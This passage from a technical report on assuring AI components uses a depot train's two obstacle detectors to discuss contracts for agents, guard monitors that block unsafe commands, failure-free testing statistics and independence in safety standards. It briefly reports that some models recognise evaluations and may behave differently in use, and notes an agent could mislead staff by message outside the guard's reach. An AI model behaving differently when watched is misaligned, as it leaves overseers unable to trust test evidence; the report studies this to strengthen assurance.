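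A majority can also agree and be wrong. Lamport and colleagues note that majority voting relies on all sound processors producing the same output, which they will do if they have the same input. Sound AI models may disagree, especially if one has a camera and another has lidar. In an example from deVadoss and Artzt, four of a car's five modules identify an object as a plastic bag and the fifth identifies it as a person. The car drives on, which is safe if the object is a bag but not if it is a person. In the depot, majority voting would likewise overrule a lone detector that had learned to recognise tarpaulins, whereas under the present rule either detector can stop the train.

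Language models may not reach agreement even when none is faulty. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of 4 to 16 agents try to settle on one of their starting numbers, with no stake in the result. Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without a faulty agent succeeded, and most of the failures in the study were groups that ran out of time. The larger of the two models tested succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the smaller in 15.8%. Both models were small by current standards, and the agents had to negotiate for themselves. deVadoss and Artzt would have ordinary software count the votes, which avoids much of this problem as long as the models choose from a short list of commands such as "brake" and "continue".

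Researchers also disagree about which kind of fault a model's mistake is. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) treats mistakes as crash faults, because they are not hostile, and so requires only 2f + 1 models. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) counts hallucinations as Byzantine, because other models cannot distinguish them from deliberate lies. A confident wrong answer is not a crash, but 2f + 1 models are still enough if reliable software collects one answer from each, the sound models all give the same answer, and no more than f models are wrong. The last two conditions are harder to support than the first, and adding models does not make either true.

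### A contract that limits rate, size and duration

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, usually by calling software tools. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a contract for agents that combines three of the four bounds. The contract contains hard constraints, which the agent must never break, and soft constraints, which it may break if it recovers in time.

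Let C_hard(t) and C_soft(t) be the fractions of the hard and soft constraints that the agent satisfies at turn t of a session that runs from turn 0 to turn T. As Bhardwaj and two co-authors restate the definition in the second paper, an agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies the contract if two conditions hold whenever the session starts in a permitted state:

Pr[C_hard(t) = 1 for every t] ≥ p

Pr[for every t with C_soft(t) < 1 − δ, some t′ from t to min(t + k, T) has C_soft(t′) ≥ 1 − δ] ≥ p

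Here p is the minimum share of sessions that must comply, δ is the largest tolerated deviation and k is the number of turns allowed for recovery. For example, an agent that dispatches the depot's trains might have one hard constraint, never to send a train onto a track where people are working, and ten soft constraints on matters such as punctuality and record-keeping. With p = 0.99, δ = 0.2 and k = 3, the agent must obey the hard constraint throughout at least 99% of sessions. In at least 99% of sessions, whenever it breaks more than two soft constraints, it must return to two or fewer within three turns.

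Under this claim, the agent can leave the same two soft constraints broken for the whole session, or break all ten repeatedly as long as it recovers each time. Because the two conditions have separate probabilities, as few as 98% of sessions may satisfy both. A claim that gives p without the session length T is badly formed, because an agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a hard constraint at each turn, independently of other turns, has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 100 turns.

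The three letters do not always mean the same thing. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that some descriptions replace the second condition with a rule that C_soft must never fall more than δ below 1, which leaves no room for recovery. In *AgentAssay* (2026), k is the number of consecutive observations over which testers measure the agent, and δ limits a score for how far the agent's behaviour has drifted. A reader who took k for a deadline would misunderstand the claim, so a template should include the full formula.

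Bhardwaj tested the contracts in 1,980 sessions with seven models. Compliance with hard constraints ranged from 88% to 100%, and the recovery success rate from 17% to 100%, so a value of p for one model can't be assumed to hold for another. The second paper therefore ties each certificate of reliability to a distribution of tasks, to particular model versions and to how the agents connect.

### A network that always fails on the same inputs

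Detector A may miss every grey tarpaulin and nothing else. A bound on its failure rate is still meaningful as long as the claim includes the operational profile, because, as Rushby argues, ordinary software bugs are just as predictable, but the circumstances that trigger them arise at random. If 1 obstacle in 2,000 is a grey tarpaulin, A meets its limit of 1 in 1,000. If roofers arrive and the proportion rises to 1 in 50, A misses 20 times as many obstacles as the limit allows, even though the model is the same.

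A duration bound is much harder to support here, because the next picture shows the same tarpaulin. *Tolerance of Design Faults* (Powell, Arlat and colleagues) describes a technique called data diversity, in which the system slightly alters the input and tries again. This can work when software fails only on rare, particular values. But a slightly shifted picture still shows the grey tarpaulin, so the technique is unlikely to make up for a gap in the training data.

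The same people may also bear the risk each time. If A overlooks anyone in grey overalls, it will always miss the one employee who wears them, even if its average is 1 miss in 1,000. The claim needs separate limits for the types of obstacle that matter most, and "people" may be too broad a type.

### A wrong prediction that harms no one

Kaakai and Raffi observe that a model with 99% accuracy is wrong about once in 100 predictions, but that many industrial systems are designed so that no single failure can directly cause an accident. In these systems, a bound on wrong predictions is still meaningful, but individual wrong predictions may not matter much. They say the danger is a model that keeps failing, because something else may fail in the meantime.

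Suppose detector A takes 10 pictures a second and is wrong about 1 in 100. If the errors are scattered, each lasts a tenth of a second, and the train hardly moves before A detects the obstacle again. If A is instead wrong about 100 pictures in a row and then right about the next 9,900, the error rate is the same, but A misses the obstacle for 10 seconds. A train moving at 2 metres per second covers 20 metres in that time.

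The operator should therefore add a bound on duration, or count failures per obstacle instead of per picture. The claim that no single failure can cause an accident also needs its own support. In the depot it depends on B detecting what A misses.

### An input outside the stated conditions

If a claim about detector A applies only in daylight, a miss at night does not make it false. For A on its own, the bound has no meaning at night. The operator still has to account for the night in the safety case, because the train may be running then. For the whole system,

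P(miss) ≤ P(miss | inside) × P(inside) + P(outside),

where "inside" means that the stated conditions hold. If A misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 inside the conditions, and 1% of obstacles appear outside them, the operator can claim only that A misses at most about 11 in 1,000.

A monitor that detects unsuitable conditions and stops the train would reduce that figure. Kaakai and Raffi report a trial of such monitors in a Renault factory, where a model inspects welds from photographs. An independent laboratory tested the monitors on 11,000 images and found that they caught between 90% and 100% of the images that were clearly too blurred or badly lit, but also raised many false alarms. With a monitor that caught 90%, the operator of the train could claim about 2 misses in 1,000, which is still twice the limit. To meet the limit, A would have to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 in daylight, to leave some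 of the allowance for misses at night.

The claim must therefore also include how often the conditions fail to hold, how reliably the system detects this, and what it does next. Stopping is a reasonable response for a depot train, but an aircraft in flight would need a different one.

### A language model whose faults cannot be listed

Nobody can list every way a general-purpose language model might go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby add that hazard analysis is difficult when the model's developers do not know where people will use it. A bound on the kinds of fault is meaningful for such a component only if it allows every kind. A bound on the failure rate can be meaningful because it requires a definition of failure and an operational profile, but no list of causes. For example, "The dispatching agent orders a train onto an occupied track in at most 1 in 10,000 requests" is a well-formed claim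 whatever the cause.

Another option is to limit the effects of faults. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend defining a region of operation in which the system stays safe and using a guard to keep it there. The guard needs only a few external measurements, much as a doctor can monitor a patient's temperature and breathing without a detailed model of the body. In the depot, a guard could compare each of the agent's commands with a list of occupied tracks and block any that conflict.

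Recent work provides proofs for designs of this kind. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves that, under four assumptions, an agent's actions always comply with its contract, whatever sequence of tool calls the agent requests. To guarantee this, the system may refuse some harmless calls. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) reaches a similar result with a monitor that allows or denies each action. This result requires no assumption about how the language model behaves, but it does assume that every relevant action passes through the monitor and that the system describes each action to the monitor correctly.

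Assumption coverage therefore matters as much as before, but it now concerns the guard. If the list of occupied tracks is an hour out of date, the guard will approve a dangerous command even though the proof is still valid. Checks on less structured outputs are harder to trust. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which also assumes nothing about the agent, uses hand-written code to judge the agent's work and acknowledges that someone has to measure how well that code performs.

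A guard also limits only the effects that pass through it. If the agent texts a member of staff that a track is clear when it isn't, the guard has no command to block. The claim has to list the effects it covers, and the operator has to make sure nobody relies on the agent's messages to decide whether a track is safe.

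## How tests of a model support a numerical bound

For a trained component, most of the evidence that a bound holds comes from tests. In the simplest case, the operator of the depot train tests detector A in a long trial, and the detector misses nothing. A longer trial with no misses can support a lower failure rate.

### The failure-free trial

If detector A misses a fraction p of obstacles, it detects any one of them with probability 1 − p. It detects n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n, provided that one result does not affect another. The operator wants a trial that a detector over the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing, so

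(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives the number of obstacles:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p.

n is 2,995 for detector A's limit of 1 miss in 1,000, and about 299,600 for the pair's limit of 1 joint miss in 100,000. If the train met 100 obstacles a day, the first trial would take a month and the second more than eight years.

Engineers say that such a trial gives 95% confidence, meaning that a detector over the limit would pass at most one such trial in 20. This is different from the probability that detector A meets its limit, which also depends on how good the detector was likely to be before the trial.

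A single miss makes the trial much longer. An operator who allows one miss needs

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05,

which gives 4,742 obstacles instead of 2,995. If A misses one obstacle in the original 2,995, the result supports a limit of only about 1.6 in 1,000. The operator also has to decide how many misses to allow before the trial starts. Someone who extends the trial to 4,742 only after seeing a miss gives a bad detector two chances to pass, and a detector right at the limit then passes about 7.6% of the time.

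Good detectors often fail such a trial too. One that misses 1 obstacle in 2,000 has half the miss rate the limit allows, but only a 22% chance of detecting all 2,995 obstacles. At 1 miss in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A supplier who expects to pass therefore needs a detector with a miss rate far below the claimed limit.

### What the rule assumes

According to *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026), this arithmetic works only if testers draw inputs from the operational profile, judge failures accurately, leave the system unchanged and run independent trials.

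Testers often break the first condition on purpose by choosing hard cases to find faults. This helps improve a product, but it does not show how often the product will fail. Zhao cites a study of nine IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in some 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The depot's operator can still include extra tests with obstacles in fog, but has to reduce their weight in the calculation to match how often fog occurs.

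The profile can matter more than the choice of model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, gave several language models two reading tests. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one and 55.2% on the other. It would answer about 87% of a user's questions correctly if 10% of them were of the harder kind, but only about 59% if 90% were. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the same change would lower its score by only about 5 points.

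An inaccurate judge makes a component look better or worse than it is. If the people reviewing the depot trial overlook one in five of A's misses, 2,995 apparent successes support only a limit of 1.25 in 1,000. Judging a language model is harder, because users may disagree about what counts as a failure. Developers often use another model as the judge, and Zhao notes that such judges can favour longer answers or their own answers. Adding a second judge does not help if both have the same bias.

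Trials are rarely independent if testers reuse inputs, so ten pictures of the same toolbox in the depot would count for little more than one. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues had three models read official web pages about nine chemical substances and list the hazards, ten times for each substance. GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 90 runs. The upper estimate of its failure probability was 3.6% when the calculation treated every run as a separate demand, but 33.5% when it treated each substance as one demand.

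### How earlier evidence can count

Bayesian methods include what the operator knew before the trial, which the failure-free rule leaves out. The assessor writes down a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it with the test results. If the earlier evidence is equivalent to 1,000 failure-free obstacles, about 2,000 more are enough to support the limit of 1 in 1,000. However, the assessor has to judge how much weight the earlier evidence deserves, and two reasonable assessors may choose priors that lead to different conclusions.

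Conservative Bayesian inference was a response to this problem. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% confident that detector A misses at most 1 obstacle in 10,000". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the claim the least support. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, derive the result for classifiers. Let a be the assessor's confidence that the failure probability is no more than a target t, and let b be the larger limit in the claim. After n successes and no failures, confidence in the claim is at least

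a(1 − t)^n / [a(1 − t)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n].

With a = 0.9, t = 1/10,000 and b = 1/1,000, detector A needs only 830 failure-free obstacles for 95% confidence, which here means a degree of belief in the claim itself. The reduction of more than 2,000 obstacles comes entirely from the assessor's 90% prior confidence, so a reviewer should ask for the evidence behind that number.

A miss greatly reduces confidence under this method. The most sceptical prior is now one in which a good detector would almost never miss, so the miss is strong evidence that A is a bad one. If the assessor also knows that even a good detector has at least a one-in-a-million chance of missing an obstacle, the trial needs about 7,660 obstacles in total. If the assessor cannot rule out arbitrarily low failure probabilities, confidence drops to zero, and no number of later successes will restore it.

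Even a worst-case method can be too optimistic if the records omit details such as the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor in a self-driving car that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. In one scenario, it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred may need about 10 trillion further successes to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who knows only that a failure occurred.

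Salako and Muhammad also examine what happens if the assessor doubts that trials are independent. As successes accumulate, confidence first rises, then falls towards zero. This happens because an unreliable monitor can go a long time without failing if conditions stay easy, as they would in the depot during a month of dry, bright weather. A very long run of successes may therefore reflect the conditions more than the monitor's reliability.

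### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that nobody can demonstrate extremely low failure rates by testing alone. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) restates the argument. If a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running for another n hours without failing. To support aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, engineers would have to run the system for about a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would still take more than a century.

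In *Establishing Fault Tolerance for a Class of Systems by Experiment* (2021), White, an engineer at NASA, thinks the risk of a misleading trial should be as small as the failure probability itself, and so replaces the 5% in the formula with one in a billion. This stricter test requires 21 billion failure-free flights. If every flight lasted ten hours, the 7,000 aircraft of the US commercial fleet would have to fly continuously for 3,000 years to complete them.

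Aircraft nevertheless enter service, because engineers have other reasons to trust them. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if conventional assurance gives 95% confidence that a system has no relevant faults, n failure-free hours support a prediction of about 10n more. Because a new aircraft type starts with a small fleet, 10,000 failure-free test hours might be enough to support a claim about the first year's 100,000 hours of flight. Experience from that year would then support a claim about the next.

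Bloomfield and Rushby add that learned components may not qualify for this tenfold gain, because the 95% depends on understanding how the system works. White hopes to shorten aircraft trials by injecting hardware faults in a laboratory, but starts from an argument that the system works correctly when no part is faulty. That argument would not hold for Detector A, which can miss a tarpaulin even when all its hardware is working. *CUBICS* (2026), which concerns estimating how learned components perform in particular situations, also describes demonstration by mileage alone as infeasible.

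The depot's limits are far less demanding than aviation's. Testing can support a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 for each detector. Collecting evidence about the pair would take eight years, which is too long, so the operator will probably try to derive the joint limit from the separate ones. That requires an argument about independence.

### The cell model of Dong and colleagues

A count of successes doesn't show how the model behaves on inputs slightly different from those tested. Changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice can change a classifier's answer. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) combined tests of such variations with the operational profile. They believed their model was the first to do so.

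Their measure, λ, is the probability that the model misclassifies the next random input, which is Q(F) for a classifier. They divide the inputs into m small regions, or cells, and calculate

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell. The worked example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which a model sorts points on a square into two classes. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights. The calculation has four steps.

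1. Divide the square into cells so small that every point in a cell has the same correct label. The closest two points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so Dong and colleagues made each cell 0.004 wide, giving 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate how likely each cell is in use. They spread a little probability around every data point, add it all up, and read off the total at the centre of each cell. Statisticians call this kernel density estimation.
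3. Estimate how often the model is wrong in each cell by trying random points from it. If the cell contains labelled data, those data supply the correct label. If it is empty, the model's own most frequent answer serves as the label. A cell with conflicting labels counts as wrong every time.
4. Multiply the two estimates for each cell and add the results.

The estimate was 0.49%, compared with an error rate of 1.8% on an ordinary test set. Without the profile it would have been 0.30%, because the model made most of its mistakes in a part of the square where inputs were common. Dong and colleagues also report an upper bound, at 97.5% confidence, that is barely higher than the estimate. Their formula and stated variance give a bound of about 0.88%. The reported bound is right only if the figures they label as variances are standard deviations.

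Photographs have too many pixels for anyone to check every cell, so Dong and colleagues use a second neural network to compress each picture into a few numbers and estimate the profile from those. They then test small regions around a random sample of the pictures and average the results, weighted by the profile. The table gives their results for two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Adversarial training means training the model on pictures altered to mislead it.

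| Image set and training | Error on ordinary test set | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For CIFAR-10, the normally trained model does better on the ordinary test and the adversarially trained model does better on λ, so a buyer's choice would depend on which figure the supplier quoted. The estimate of 31.5% assumes that all small alterations to a picture are equally likely in use. A depot camera may never produce most of these alterations, in which case the ordinary test could be the better guide.

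### The vehicle case studies

Dong and colleagues applied the model to two vehicles, a simulated underwater robot and a real wheeled robot called Jackal. The underwater robot had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage, and Jackal had to recognise five traffic signs. Both used the object detector YOLOv3. The table gives average precision on test data, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

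| Test | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater robot, all objects | 0.917 | 0.854 |
| Docking cage only | 0.911 | 0.715 |
| Wheeled robot, all signs | 0.988 | 0.801 |
| One-way sign only | 0.990 | 0.520 |

The paper plots λ for the vehicles as curves without stating the values. The curves level off as the sample of regions grows. Adversarial training reduced λ for the underwater robot. Dong and colleagues warn that it may have made the wheeled robot's detector less reliable, because precision fell so much. That detector also did badly on one-way signs, which the average does not show.

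Neither study compares λ with a required limit. Dong and colleagues suggest that an underwater robot should be at least as safe as human divers, but they found records of divers' performance may be too scarce to set a numerical limit. The studies therefore show that engineers can calculate λ for a working robot, but not that either robot was reliable enough for its job.

Another study applied the method to a tool that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. The result was about the same as an estimate from 100,000 random samples, which is good evidence that the calculation works once the profile is known.

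### Assumptions and templates

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions and acknowledge that some are weak. They assume that the data represent the operational profile, but say this may be false because developers usually collect similar amounts of data for every category. They also assume that errors in the estimates for different cells are independent, which they call hard to justify. For photographs, they ignore uncertainty in the individual estimates and count only the uncertainty from sampling.

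Empty cells are the most serious problem for a detector with a gap in its training data. Suppose nobody has labelled a picture of a grey tarpaulin. If Detector A outputs "clear" throughout that cell, the method treats "clear" as the correct label and estimates the error as zero. The version for photographs would skip the cell because it starts from existing pictures. Dong and colleagues recognise that a model may do worse than chance in some regions, and suggest finding these by other means or paying people to label more data. Until someone does so, λ covers only the obstacles the operator already knows about.

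The paper turns the method into templates in CAE notation. The main claim is that λ is below a required limit at a stated confidence, and each of the four steps has its own argument. The assumptions appear as side claims that the user must justify. The paper defines an input as the frame in which an object first comes into view, so later frames of the same object do not count as extra trials. The templates leave location, timing and tracking undeveloped. Detector A could therefore satisfy the claim about classification and still report an obstacle too late for the train to stop.

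### Later work on language models

Xingyu Zhao, who co-wrote the paper, has since helped extend the approach to language models. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who include Zhao, replace cells with types of task, such as programming and reading comprehension, and weight each by how often a user needs it. They use a range of priors instead of one, and so report a range of failure probabilities. Their method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, so it does not cover agents that remember earlier work. Tunctürk and colleagues use the resulting ranges to assess systems that combine several models.

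In the 2026 paper, Zhao returns to small variations in the input. A language model may answer a request correctly when it is worded one way and incorrectly when it is worded another. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. An assessor therefore needs to know how often users make each request and how often they phrase it in each way.

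Zhao's example claim is that, with 95% confidence, a customer-support model fails seriously in fewer than 2.5% of conversations about billing disputes. The failure-free rule would require only 119 independent conversations. Most of the work would be collecting a representative sample and judging the conversations correctly.

None of these three papers uses a measured profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues substitute the sizes of public test sets, Tunctürk and colleagues declare a profile without measuring it, and Zhao's method is still a research plan. The statistical methods have improved since 2021, but users still have to find out for themselves what inputs their systems will receive.

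### Threats to test evidence from current models

A model may give different outputs for the same input. Language models often choose their words partly at random, and even a fixed classifier's outputs can vary. *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* (2025) reports that the order in which a graphics chip adds numbers can shift the boundary between a classifier's answers, because each addition involves rounding. The classifier might detect an obstacle close to that boundary on one run and miss it on the next. The failure-free rule still works if testers draw a new input for every trial, since p then averages over both inputs and runs. Repeating the same inputs shows how much the outputs vary, but adds little evidence about other inputs.

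Conditions may also change after the test. Zhao counts a language model service's hidden instructions, document search, filters and choice of server as part of the tested system, along with the model. Tunctürk and colleagues called two commercial models by general names without specifying dated versions, so a later user of those names might get different models. Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the period between significant updates or changes in the operating environment.

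A model's training data may include the test. The hazard classifications that Tunctürk and colleagues used are public, and although they told the models not to rely on general knowledge of chemistry, they could not enforce this. A correct answer might therefore have come from the training data instead of the page. The depot's operator can reduce this risk by collecting new pictures after the supplier has finished training and not sharing them with the supplier.

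Some models also recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently in use. In a test that AISI reported in December 2026, a frontier model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

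## What counts as independence, and what standards ask for

To derive the limit of 1 joint miss in 100,000 from the two separate limits, the depot's operator has to argue that the detectors are independent. Engineers use "independent" in at least five senses, and only one describes how often both detectors miss the same obstacle.

### Five meanings of independence

- Organisational independence means that different people, under different management, build or check the two components.
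- Non-interference means that a failure of one component in use cannot cause the other to fail.
- Design independence means that the components work in different ways, as a camera and lidar do.
- Independence of data and evidence means that the components learned from different examples, or that their test results come from different sources.
- Statistical independence means that a failure of one component makes a failure of the other neither more nor less likely.

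For detectors A and B, statistical independence means that, for the next obstacle drawn from the operational profile,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses).

If each detector misses exactly 1 obstacle in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 1 case in 1,000,000. This is ten times better than the operator's joint limit of 1 in 100,000, so the operator can tolerate some dependence. Dividing the joint limit by A's limit of 1 in 1,000 shows that B may miss at most 1 in 100 of the obstacles that A misses.

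A single shared gap can break this condition. Suppose 1 obstacle in 2,000 is a grey tarpaulin, and both detectors miss every grey tarpaulin and nothing else. Each detector easily meets its own limit, but together they miss 50 times as many obstacles as the joint limit allows.

The table gives cases in which two components are independent in one sense but not in another.

| Independent | Not independent | Example |
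|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Designs | Two firms license the same base model, and each trains it further for depot work |
| Organisations | Operation | A and B come from unrelated suppliers, but A's pictures overload the train's network and delay B's signal to stop |
| Operation | Designs | Two copies of one detector run on separate computers with separate power supplies |
| Designs | Data | One detector examines single pictures and another looks for movement, but both learned from the same recordings |
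| Data | Organisations | One team trains two detectors on recordings from different depots |
| Data | Failures | A learned from photographs of one depot and B from lidar scans of another, but fog hides obstacles from both |
| Failures | Organisations and designs | One firm sells two identical units that fail only through random faults in separate circuits |

Separate organisations, non-interference, different designs and different data each remove some causes of joint failure, which is good reason to expect fewer joint misses. For example, tarpaulins are less likely to be missing from both detectors' training pictures if each detector's team chooses its own pictures than if one team supplies both sets.

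These measures would establish statistical independence only if they removed every shared cause of failure, and nobody can list all the causes of a trained model's mistakes. Some shared causes also lie outside the components. For example, a small, dark object flat on the track is hard for any detector to see. Such differences in difficulty make failures coincide (measured as covariance) even when two detectors have nothing in common.

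### Six things that two AI components can share

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six dependencies that can give two AI components the same weaknesses, which an operator can use to look for shared causes. The paper is about software security, where closely related models may write a program, review it and search it for flaws, but the list also applies to most other pairs of models.

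| Dependency | What two components may share | Ways to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training examples, such as the same public code or documents | Ask suppliers to disclose overlaps; plant marked items in public sources |
| Model lineage | The same base model, "teacher" model or type of architecture | Compare the components' mistakes on a set of known faults |
| Training procedure | A supplier's training methods, safety-training data and evaluations | Compare models from different suppliers; hide from a judge which model produced each output |
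| Toolchain | Surrounding software, standing instructions or document search | Audit the configuration; plant harmless test instructions |
| Verification method | Learned judgement in both the component and its check | Measure joint failures for each type of fault; list the types that rule-based tools cover |
| What the check is made against | The model's own expectations, or the same flawed specification | Have the owner of the requirement review it; plant known errors in it |

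Changing supplier changes the training procedure but only part of the model's lineage, because suppliers often train on the same public data. Ghanem cites a study of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable and that the models made broadly the same coding errors. The study is good evidence that models from different suppliers share types of error, but weaker evidence that they fail together, because two models can make the same type of error on different tasks.

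The last dependency could be the hardest for the depot's operator to notice. If the suppliers and the trial's reviewers all take "obstacle" to mean a person or vehicle, nobody will record a miss when the detectors ignore a toolbox. As Ghanem argues, a check against a specification cannot find an error in that specification, so whoever owns the requirement has to review it.

The list leaves out physical causes, such as fog and a shared power supply, which the depot's operator would have to add. It also gives no way to quantify shared dependencies. Two detectors that share one item out of six could fail together more often than two that share three, if the one item is a data set with no tarpaulins. Ghanem therefore wants engineers to measure the coincident-failure ratio, which compares the actual number of joint failures with the number expected if the detectors were independent, and to measure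 it again after every update. If B's supplier retrains B on pictures labelled by A's supplier, last year's result no longer applies.

Ghanem also treats independence as a property of a pair, so a checker may be independent of one model but not of another. This applies to human checkers too. A staff member who reviews pictures that detector A has already marked "clear" may well accept A's mistakes. Ghanem cites research in which people relied less on a machine when they had to judge for themselves before seeing its answer. The operator could apply this with little effort by hiding A's output until the reviewer has decided.

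### Separate people, managers and budgets

IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, describes independence in terms of who does the checking. It recognises three forms:

- Technical independence: the checkers did not develop the system and form their own view of it.
- Managerial independence: the checkers decide what to examine and do not answer to the development team.
- Financial independence: the developer does not control the checkers' budget.

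Fully independent verification and validation requires an organisation with all three. Without these rules, a supplier that is late with detector A might tell its own testers to skip the foggy pictures, or cut their funding before they get to those pictures.

Ghanem objects that two organisations could meet all three conditions while using the same base model, and so have the same blind spots. A shared model arguably undermines technical independence, but an assessor would first have to find out about it, and an organisation chart does not show which models a firm licenses. The objection is fair for AI checkers, but Ghanem still considers the three conditions useful for human reviewers, because they were designed for people.

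### Failures that spread and failures with a common cause

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, uses "independence" in two senses. Independence between elements means that there are no dependent failures, whether cascading (the failure of one element causes another to fail) or common-cause (a single event or fault makes both fail). "Freedom from interference" is a weaker condition that rules out only cascading failures. The standard also uses "independence" for the organisational separation of people who perform different tasks.

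Developers have a strong incentive to claim that two elements are independent. Under ISO 26262, if the elements are sufficiently independent, developers can divide a safety requirement between them and develop each to a lower integrity level than a single element would need. To support the claim, they carry out a dependent-failure analysis, in which they look for possible shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply, common input data, heat or identical parts, and then remove or control each one.

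In the depot, this analysis would probably show that A and B use the same network. It would be less likely to show that both sets of training data lack tarpaulins, since no wiring diagram or parts list includes that. An engineer could add training data and model lineage to the list of possible causes, but would depend on the suppliers for that information.

Architecture can also make some components irrelevant to a safety claim. Neogi (2024), in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards*, a NASA presentation to a US aviation regulators' meeting, sets out an argument in three parts:

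1. Given the architecture, the specifications of the components and the assumptions about their surroundings are enough to meet the safety requirement.
2. Architectural principles show that only certain components matter at a given level of rigour. Neogi calls this the independence argument.
3. Those components behave as they should.

If the AI agent that dispatches the depot's trains cannot release the brakes, the operator can leave it out of the argument that the train stops whenever a detector reports an obstacle. The operator then doesn't have to estimate how often the agent fails. This does not help with the joint limit, because that limit concerns both detectors, and both remain relevant under this architecture.

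Neogi also warns that engineers cannot yet infer a whole system's properties from those of its AI components alone. Even if the operator could show that A and B each behave as specified, it would still need evidence about the pair to support the joint limit.

Two reports for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also focus on non-interference. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems within the UK* (2026) suggests that nuclear sites start with AI that has little or no direct effect on safety, such as a model that predicts when equipment will need maintenance. Even for such systems, Adelard considers it crucial that the safety case contain a solid argument that the AI's failures are independent of the safe operation of the wider system.

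That argument has to cover people as well as equipment. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) gives the example of an AI tool that produces diagnostics but cannot shut anything down. An operator may still act on a wrong diagnosis. The route map adds that a system with no safety role can increase risk if its frequent false alarms strain operators. To rule out such effects, engineers need to identify everything the AI might do, which Adelard thinks they are unlikely to manage for a system with much autonomy.

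Adelard also doubts that a conventional system could serve as a backup for most AI components, because a site that had such a system would probably use it instead of the AI. The backup will more often be a person or another model. A check on the model's own confidence is a poor substitute, since it is nearly always part of the model or depends on its output. If detector A misidentifies a tarpaulin and gives a high confidence score, the check will miss the error.

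These reports are advice. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project in which regulators and nuclear companies examined two uses of AI to interpret images. They found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing rules, but ONR states that the findings are not a formal regulatory position. British nuclear regulation sets goals and leaves the methods to site operators. An operator who relied on two models would have to argue that the models are independent, and ONR's assessors would decide whether to accept the argument.

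### Diversity among trained models

ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety-related systems, covers redundancy between trained models directly. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. It describes several forms of redundancy, including repeated computation with a vote, comparison with a mathematical model of the system, and groups of neural networks that decide together. To make redundancy more effective, developers can vary eight things:

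- the team
- the rules for labelling data
- the formulation of the problem
- the training data
- the hardware
- the sensors
- the methods of self-checking
- the AI technology itself

Unlike Ghanem's list, this one includes sensors and hardware, so it suits the depot train better. The camera and lidar count as different sensors, and the operator could ask the suppliers about most of the other items. But the list does not mention a shared base model. Two teams could adapt the same model using different data and labelling rules, and appear diverse in both respects.

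The report is too optimistic about one form of redundancy, which it calls N-version programming. It states that developers train several models independently, so that the models are unlikely to be wrong on the same test cases. Separate training makes shared errors less likely but does not rule them out. If tarpaulins are rare in every depot, models trained separately on different data could all fail on them.

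TR 5469 also describes supervision, in which a conventional safety function sets the range of outputs that an AI component may use. That function doesn't learn from the model's training data, so it need not have the same gaps as the model. If the range is too narrow, the AI component behaves just like the safety function and adds nothing. Limits on individual outputs are not enough for a system that responds slowly, such as a moving train, because the safety function has to act while a safe stop is still possible.

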